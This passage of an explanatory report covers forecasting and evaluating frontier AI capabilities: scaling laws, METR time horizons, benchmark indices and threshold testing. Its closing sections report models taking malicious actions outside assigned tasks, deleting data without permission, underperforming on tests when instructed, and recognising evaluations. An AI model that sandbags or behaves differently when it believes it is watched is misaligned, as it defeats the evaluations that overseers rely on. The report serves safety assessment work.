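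Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers, a problem Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) examine in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40 percent. If it spreads the other 60 percent evenly over three wrong answers, it picks the right one. If it puts 45 percent on a single wrong answer, it picks that instead. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, so a forecaster also needs to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers change as models grow.

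Researchers have found signals that predict capabilities better than average loss does. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses task-specific measurements from the first 80,000 training steps to predict scores after 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to make the forecasts. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for S-curves. Both methods use results from earlier in a model's own training, so a developer would get a warning during the large run rather than before it.

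### Why steady progress can look sudden

Suppose a task has ten equally hard steps and a model must get all of them right. A model that succeeds at each step 50 percent of the time would complete the task about once in a thousand attempts, so a test with a hundred attempts would probably record no successes. At 80 percent per step, the model would complete the task 11 percent of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). At 90 percent it would do so 35 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 60 percent of the time. An evaluator who looked only at completed tasks might therefore see several generations of models fail and then one succeed, although the underlying skill had improved steadily.

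Researchers have long disagreed about "emergent" abilities, which seem to be absent in smaller models and then appear in larger ones. Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that the scoring often creates this jump, and that a measure that gives partial credit would show gradual improvement. Other researchers have since found tasks where the jump remains even with such a measure. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, accept both findings and quote a description of these tasks as "stubbornly emergent".

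The dispute matters more for forecasting harm than for judging it. An attacker who completes nine of ten steps has still failed, so the all-or-nothing score may be the right one for a risk model, even if it creates a misleading curve. For forecasting, the developer would do better to measure each step separately, which is possible only if it knows the steps and its small models sometimes complete each one.

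Lourie, Hu and Cho also checked how often task performance follows a predictable curve. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier set of experiments and found that performance improved smoothly and in a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or jumped.

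The results also depended on details that might seem unimportant. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text, whichever of two sets of training data had seemed better for a task could now seem worse. They then compared two research teams' results on ten tasks that both teams had used, and showed three on which the trends differed. On one of these, a test of common sense, one team's models improved steadily while the other's scores went up and down.

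The 39 percent figure comes from small models, ordinary academic benchmarks and a strict standard that counted an S-curve with a sharp rise as a jump, so it isn't an estimate of how many dangerous abilities developers could predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho also suggest that better techniques may overcome some of the problems. Still, the figure is a good reason to distrust a forecast for a new task until the developer has shown that the task follows a predictable curve.

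### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

A forecast of pretraining loss doesn't include the effects of reinforcement learning, though Kaplan considers it a good guide to a model's strength just before that stage. Later training can add a lot of capability to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

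Developers have also increased reinforcement learning quickly, with OpenAI using more than ten times as much compute for it in o3 as in o1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make its results as predictable as those of pretraining. In experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), they fitted the curve

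*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*U* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ʰ).

*R* is the share of attempts that succeed after reinforcement learning with compute *C*, *R*₀ is the share at the start, and *U* is the ceiling that the model approaches. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *h* sets how steep the curve is. For example, if *R*₀ is 20 percent, *U* is 60 percent, *M* is 10,000 GPU-hours and *h* is 1, the model succeeds on 40 percent of attempts after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50 percent after 30,000, and 56 percent after 90,000.

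In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict results up to 100,000. The actual results closely matched the prediction. When they repeated a run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by only about 2 percentage points.

That is a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from runs ten thousand times smaller. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. The ceiling depends on the training method too. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. If a developer made such an improvement after its forecast, its model would be more capable than predicted.

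Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such forecasts also work for other subjects. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice as much compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but much less so for individual coding and planning tests. The effect of mathematics training on other abilities also depended on the model. With the same training data, the scores of Qwen and a Gemma model moved in opposite directions on many tests from other subjects.

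Cheng and colleagues also compared the S-curve with a simpler formula in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the early data almost perfectly, but their predictions for later training differed because only the S-curve levels off. The mathematics run stayed closer to the simpler formula, while the mixed run levelled off. A developer therefore can't tell from a good fit to early results whether the model is near its ceiling. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) report steady gains like those the simpler formula describes, which show that reinforcement learning can go smoothly but not how long the gains will last.

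Longer reasoning when a model is in use can also raise its scores sharply, with no further training. Suppose a model succeeds at each step of the ten-step task 80 percent of the time, but with more time it can notice a failed step and retry it once. Its success rate per step rises to 96 percent, and its success rate on the whole task rises from 11 to 66 percent.

Forecasters can sometimes predict how a model's performance changes as it reasons for longer. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) includes a formula that extrapolated a model's error rate on mathematics competition problems as the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. But this relationship can change during training. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning, and on some tests the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again by writing more. Meta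 also runs several agents in parallel on hard problems, so a forecast for a single agent could understate what the system can do.

A developer can allow for the effect of later training by looking at the highest scores that models with the same pretraining budget have reached after such training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates these limits using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. The limits estimated from earlier models held for later ones on four of six benchmarks, but the limit in mathematics kept rising.

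### What a risk assessor can use

Suppose the capability threshold is a score of 60 percent on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and the S-curve from the earlier example applies. The developer predicts a loss of 1.0 on the correct answers but could be wrong by 0.05 either way, so the score could be anywhere from 53 to 72 percent. The developer can't tell whether the model will cross the threshold, but it has good reason to start building the safeguards before training and to test the model at several points during the run.

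For many of the most serious risks, a developer can't calculate even a range like this. Its small models may fail completely at a long hacking operation, and it may have too few tasks to average out the noise. If it then predicts that the new model will score zero, it is doing little more than repeating the small models' results. The developer will also train the final system with reinforcement learning and give it access to tools, and the small pretraining runs include neither.

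The loss forecast is still useful for comparing a planned model with earlier ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if nobody could have predicted them. If a planned model uses the same data as one the developer has already tested and is forecast to reach the same loss, the old results are a reasonable guide to the new model before further training. If its forecast loss is well below that of any earlier model, the developer has no such guide and needs a wider safety margin.

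Outsiders see very little of this work. In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal. But its GPT-4 report included forecasts only for loss and coding, and omitted the model's size and training compute. Meta says that it fitted a scaling law to small models, and that its new recipe matches the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Its announcement contains no forecast of dangerous abilities, and Meta bases its conclusions about them on tests of the trained model.

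Kaplan notes that AI companies rarely share data on loss. The curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are a welcome exception, but they mostly show how finished models performed. Marin discloses more about its forecasts than these companies do, publishing both its method and its models, but the tests whose results it forecasts cover general knowledge, coding and school mathematics.

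Regulators have begun to ask developers for forecasts. If developers registered predictions of dangerous abilities before training and published them afterwards, outsiders could see how often and by how much models exceeded the predictions. That record would help show how wide a safety margin the next model needs.

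## Forecasting from trends and expert judgement

Developers, regulators and outsiders can forecast AI abilities without access to a training run, either by extending the trend in published test results or by asking people with good forecasting records. Such forecasts ignore the details of any particular model, but they can cover abilities that a developer's small models lack. A developer can also make them before it has designed the model it is worried about.

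### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the best-known of these trends in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives the model the same tasks, with suitable tools and six attempts at each, and checks the results for cheating. Then it fits a curve to the model's success rate, which can be written as

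*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is 12 hours and *b* is 0.6, the model succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks and 80 percent of tasks that take a person about 1 hour 10 minutes. These values are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The relevant figure depends on the threat model. An attacker who can easily retry may succeed with a model that fails half the time, while an attacker who has only one chance needs a more reliable model.

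The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model runs for 12 hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The human times come from people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, and someone who already knows the code would often be quicker. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

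### How fast the horizon grows

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* in *t* months, so small differences in *d* change the forecast a lot. Over 18 months, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 6, and a four-month doubling time multiplies it by about 23. A 12-hour horizon would grow to about 71 hours (roughly nine working days) at the slower rate and 271 hours (roughly seven working weeks) at the faster one.

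METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that AI models' time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the apparent speed-up came from a change of tasks. On METR's older task set, the doubling times since 2023 and 2024 were 165 and 109 days. The new set lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper.

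The time-horizon scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the growth in those years may be due more to the scale than to improvements in the models, but this can't explain the growth since then.

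The human times are another source of error. METR treats them as exact, even where few people finished the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The check also found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is almost five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The trend is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of when one will reach a particular horizon.

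The horizon in late 2026 is harder to estimate because METR's test has too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was right, ten more months of growth would put the horizon in early December at about 35, 59 or 124 hours, depending on which of METR's three doubling times one uses.

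METR released an update in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

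Time horizons are also harder to interpret for very long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that teams routinely divide a year-long software project into pieces, although an hour of debugging can't usefully be split among several people. If dividing projects works for AI agents too, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that it would work completely, because someone still has to divide the project well. But a developer shouldn't assume that a model is incapable of causing a harm that takes a year of work just because its measured horizon is shorter than a year.

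### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, so that it can compare models that never took the same tests. It borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which puts the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests on the same scale. In its basic form,

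expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise. Epoch estimates all of these together. Models that took both an old benchmark and a newer, harder one link the two, much as pupils who sat two exams would let a school compare the exams.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and *a* is 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 would score 50 percent, one at 164 would score 80 percent, and one at 174 would score 92 percent. The last ten points of capability add only 12 percentage points to the score, so the benchmark has begun to saturate, and Epoch needs harder ones to tell the best models apart.

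Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On November 11, *The Epoch Brief* gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous high, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That gain is about what the earlier trend would add in a little over four months. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that the scale fixes GPT-5 at 150. At 14 points a year, the best score would have risen from there to about 167 or 168 in fifteen months, which is below Fable 5.2's 174.

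The index is useful for detecting changes in a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the underlying method, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations, such as those AI might cause by speeding up AI research. Epoch AI cautions that its method looks for a single date when progress sped up, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual.

An index can hide a model's strength in a particular field, and it can also mislead about the size of a trend. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a true unit. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that a rise from 160 to 170 on the index is as big an improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. A steady rise of 14 points a year could therefore hide an acceleration or a slowdown in what models can do.

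### Predicting one test from others

An observational scaling law uses the scores of public models, so the forecaster doesn't have to train a series of models specially. The forecaster collects many models' results on many benchmarks, reduces them to one or a few measures of general ability, and fits a curve from general ability to the score on the test of interest. The forecaster then extends the trend in general ability to a future date and reads the expected score off the curve.

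Using data from public models costs almost nothing compared with training new ones. It also captures the effects of reinforcement learning and better tools, to the extent that the public models already had them. But the models differ in many ways at once, and their developers may have tuned some of them for the tests in the data.

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted Mythos's time horizon before METR had published one. It used a curve relating general capability scores to time horizons, which fitted 14 reasoning models very closely and gave an estimate of 16 hours for Mythos. The prediction was difficult to check because 16 hours was also the limit of what METR could measure reliably.

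A better way to check a forecasting method is to backtest it, which means hiding the recent results, predicting them from the older ones, and comparing the two. Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six methods on 38 models. They then forecast results for the start of 2026 with a method that predicts a model's general rating from its release date, and its benchmark score from that rating. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they predicted 54 percent for a simple agent and 87 percent for the best one. They warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had not allowed for longer reasoning. The 87 percent forecast was slightly too high, since the best model at the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 81 percent.

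That is a good forecast for a year ahead, but a benchmark can become an unreliable basis for forecasting. OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. A score that levels off near the top may therefore reflect flaws in the tests more than limits in the models' abilities.

The largest gap may be between benchmarks and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. A reconstruction from the Epoch index put the best 80 percent horizon on September 1, 2026 at 26.7 hours. By Naam's figures, that was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam concludes that popular forecasts badly overestimate what AI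 can do.

The comparison is fair as a warning about messy work, but the 80 percent level exaggerates the gap. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks staff give an AI may be impossible. If a fifth of them were, no model could exceed 80 percent. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate doubled in seven months but was still far below the benchmark trend. Which measure a developer should use depends on the harm. Attackers can often check whether a break-in has worked, so hacking resembles METR's tasks more than most office work does.

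### The record of experts and AI forecasters

Expert panels can consider evidence that benchmarks don't capture, but they have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Models reached that standard in 2025. In the institute's biological risk study, the typical expert did not expect AI to match top virologists on the troubleshooting test before 2030, although OpenAI's o3 had already done so.

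Specialists who follow the trend closely make the same mistake. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By March 5, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. Cotra had started from the long-run trend and adjusted only a little for signs that progress had sped up.

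Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably strong arguments that models might reach an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 fell far short. Forecasters expected AI to help novices in the laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit. Experts seem to underestimate test scores more often than practical effects, so a developer should ask them about each separately.

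Forecasts for broader milestones are much further apart. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in November that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August, the most bullish of them gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

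These forecasts concern different milestones. The institute's covers every occupation, including the hardest, while a company could reach the other with AI that is still poor at many jobs. A developer worried about automated research therefore can't use 2050 as its deadline. Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on one METR estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, though METR would not be surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

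AI systems now forecast about as well as good human forecasters, at least over a few months. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. A separate comparison in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

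A developer could have such systems update hundreds of forecasts every day, which no expert panel would do. But this record comes from questions that resolved quickly. Nobody has had time to find out whether the systems can predict dangerous abilities two years ahead, and they may share the blind spots of the human forecasts they learned from.

### Turning a forecast into a schedule

A developer needs a forecast to provide lead time. Suppose a developer decided in February 2026 that a model with an 80-hour time horizon would need stronger safeguards, which would take nine months to build. The time available would depend on how quickly time horizons double and on where Opus 4.6's true horizon lay within METR's confidence interval.

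| True horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 27 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| 12 hours | 19 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 66 hours | 2 months | 1 month | less than 1 month |

The developer needs nine months and has 11 in the middle case of the table. In four of the nine cases it has less than nine months, and a plan built around the single most likely date would fail in all four.

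The developer should instead start work once there is a meaningful chance of crossing the threshold before the safeguards are ready. If *p* is the chance that waiting until the next review would leave it unprotected, *K* the cost of starting now, and *V* the loss if it is caught out, it should start when

*p* × *V* > *K*.

If starting early costs $3 million and being unprepared would cost $60 million, the developer should start when *p* exceeds 5 percent. These figures cover only the developer's own losses, and counting harm to the public would lower the threshold. The developer can afford to act on the early end of the range because it is only starting to build something it will probably need anyway. The same forecast would be much weaker grounds for halting development.

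The trend can change while the developer is building. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the 2026 data, predicts that the recent pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so quickly. AI that speeds up research would instead increase the pace. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon would grow about 51-fold in 18 months, compared with 23-fold if every doubling took four months. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A developer should therefore redo its forecast after every major release, including its competitors'.

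Public trends also lag behind the most capable models, because they date each model by its release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but most forecasters never see such models. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and the time horizon doubles every four months, its best internal model could have nearly three times the horizon of its best public one. The developer can correct for this lag with its own test results. A regulator with only public scores has to allow for a shorter lead time without knowing how many months to subtract.

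## Testing a model against its thresholds

A forecast helps a developer prepare, but the developer has to test the model to find out whether it has crossed a capability threshold. The most convincing tests are slow and expensive, so developers usually start with cheap automated tests and continue only if the results are inconclusive.

### From automated tests to trials with people

The quickest check is to compare the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe without special safeguards, the developer can usually stop there. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice, calls this a relative capability assessment.

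If the new model scores higher, the developer tests for abilities that would remove a bottleneck, an obstacle that currently stops people from causing severe harm. OpenAI thinks practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting, is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from four automated tests of this skill for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. OpenAI based the thresholds on how well human experts did.

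| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

With refusals counted as correct, Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI couldn't use these tests to rule out the ability. The scores don't prove that Astra would help a novice succeed, because answering questions about an experiment is easier than doing one.

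The next step is expert red teaming, in which specialists work through realistic scenarios with the model and judge how useful its answers would be to an attacker. An uplift trial, such as the laboratory trial with 153 novices, comes closer still to real misuse by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

These trials often have too few participants to detect a modest effect. Suppose a trial has 75 people in each group, about the size of that one, and 5 percent succeed without AI. The trial would have about a four in five chance of detecting a rise to 20 percent with AI, but only about a one in five chance of detecting a rise to 10 percent. A trial can also exaggerate the danger, since the organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which an attacker would have to arrange alone. Because trials are expensive, the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them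 periodically to assess the general state of AI, rather than for every release.

Outside organisations can check the developer's work. For Astra, SecureBio tested biological abilities and Irregular tested hacking, while Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute looked for misaligned behaviour. But developers control how much time and access outsiders get. Apollo had three days, including only two with high-volume access to a version that showed the model's reasoning.

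### Drawing out a model's full ability

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability, so developers try to draw out as much of that ability as a realistic attacker could, a process called elicitation. A novice attacker might use ordinary tools and publicly known techniques. A well-funded group might also be able to retrain the model.

Refusals are the most obvious reason a score can be too low. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra's true score could be anywhere from 63 to 90 percent, depending on how many of the refused questions it could have answered, and that range includes the 80 percent threshold. Developers therefore keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, trained to refuse less, and use them for some of the most sensitive tests.

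Repeated attempts also raise a model's chance of success. A model that solves a problem 20 percent of the time has a 67 percent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. In one of OpenAI's main hacking benchmarks, the score for each task combines what the model achieved over five attempts. For its most demanding tests, OpenAI also let Astra search the web and direct up to 64 other agents.

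Testers then have to work out what caused the model's failures. An attacker could easily fix a badly written prompt or a broken tool, so failures with these causes are weak evidence that the risk is low. The Forum recommends working with the staff who did the model's later training, since they usually know best how to get good results from it.

Developers repeat tests during training because abilities can appear at any point. Before the model is ready for ordinary benchmarks, they can measure how well it predicts technical text. Many also decide in advance to run a full assessment after a certain rise in scores or a certain amount of time. Near release, some test a snapshot of the model and then use automated measurements to check that later changes haven't altered it much. The Forum considers these checks unreliable so far, so developers have to allow for gains made after the snapshot.

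### When a developer can't rule a capability out

Let *s* be the model's best score, *g* the largest gain that better elicitation could plausibly bring, and *T* the threshold. The developer can rule out the capability only if

*s* + *g* < *T*.

Suppose the threshold is 60 percent, the model scores 50 percent, and better tools have raised the scores of similar models by as much as 15 points. With such tools the model might reach 65 percent, so a cautious developer treats it as having crossed the threshold even though it hasn't done so in any test.

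Anthropic followed this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections. The company couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, as it had for every earlier model. It hadn't determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution and continued its evaluation. These included filters aimed narrowly at weapons-related requests and tighter security for the model's weights.

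The later laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices, which is some evidence that the precaution was unnecessary, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. Anthropic also had to decide before those results existed. If it had waited for proof of danger, users would have had the model without the safeguards in the meantime.

A less obvious drawback of the rule is that once a developer has put the safeguards in place, it has less reason to pay for a trial that could settle the question. OpenAI likewise treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and says further laboratory studies may change this conclusion.

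### What a clean result proves

Suppose a developer tests a safeguard 3,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. It is approximately

*p* = 3/*n*.

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is no higher than 0.1 percent. At 10 million relevant requests a day, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 10,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that failures would average no more than one a day, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

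The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. In simulated hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions outside its assigned task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. This change in wording cut the failure rate from 12 to 0.4 percent, so neither figure describes the model's behaviour in general.

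Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some probability of producing an unwanted answer, even if that probability is one in a million. The researchers estimate this probability for each test query, instead of recording only whether a single answer was bad. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds, they expect roughly

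−ln *Q*(*n*) = *K*/*n*ᵇ,

where *K* and *b* are fitted constants.

Suppose one query in 100 has at least a one-in-100-million chance of producing the behaviour, and one query in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The left side of the formula has halved, from 18.4 to 9.2. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst of 10,000 queries would have about a one-in-100 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about a one-in-ten chance. The developer would almost certainly see no failures in a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each, but it could predict that some would appear after release.

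Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that sought dangerous chemical and biological information from two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. Predictions that are too low give false reassurance, and the method made them 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

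The method depends on the ten riskiest queries in the test, so an unlucky sample can distort the forecast. It also assumes that people send the same kinds of query after release and don't adapt to what works. A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), reports similar success with 7,725 queries. Estimates from 30 percent of them reliably predicted how likely the rest were to include a query above a given level of risk, but that test also used queries of the same kind.

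OpenAI made its tests more realistic by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents. An automated monitor flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 tasks (0.063 percent). It flagged the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 73 (0.135 percent). A test of a few hundred tasks would probably have been too small to compare rates this low. The figures come from tasks set by OpenAI's own engineers, and the company warns against applying them directly to outside users.

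### Saturated, contaminated and recognised tests

OpenAI has retired both tests it used for its High threshold in cybersecurity because they were saturated, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table for the same reason. A saturated test may still show that a model has crossed an old threshold, but not how close it is to the next one. OpenAI introduced three new tests for its Critical threshold in biology and kept an older one. Astra fell short on all four, but OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

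A test is contaminated when the model has already seen the problems or their answers. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark based on known flaws in browser software, but in at least one task it relied on its memory of a different published flaw. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, so memory can't explain all of its advantage.

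Contamination can inflate a score and cause a false alarm, but it does less harm to tests meant to rule out a capability, because a low score is still reassuring. Errors that make a model look weaker or better behaved than it is are more dangerous. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on tests undetected when instructed to.

A model may also change its behaviour because it recognises that it is being tested. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7 percent at the same high setting. Given Astra's rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that seeing little misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

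Suppose a developer sees no failures in 3,000 trials, but the model recognises half of them as tests. Only the other 1,500 are evidence about ordinary use, so the highest plausible failure rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Running more trials won't help if the model recognises all of them as tests.

Realistic tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than its predecessor. This makes it less likely that Astra looked better only because it recognized the tests. But the check misses any recognition that a model doesn't write down, and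 Astra tends to write shorter reasoning than its predecessor.

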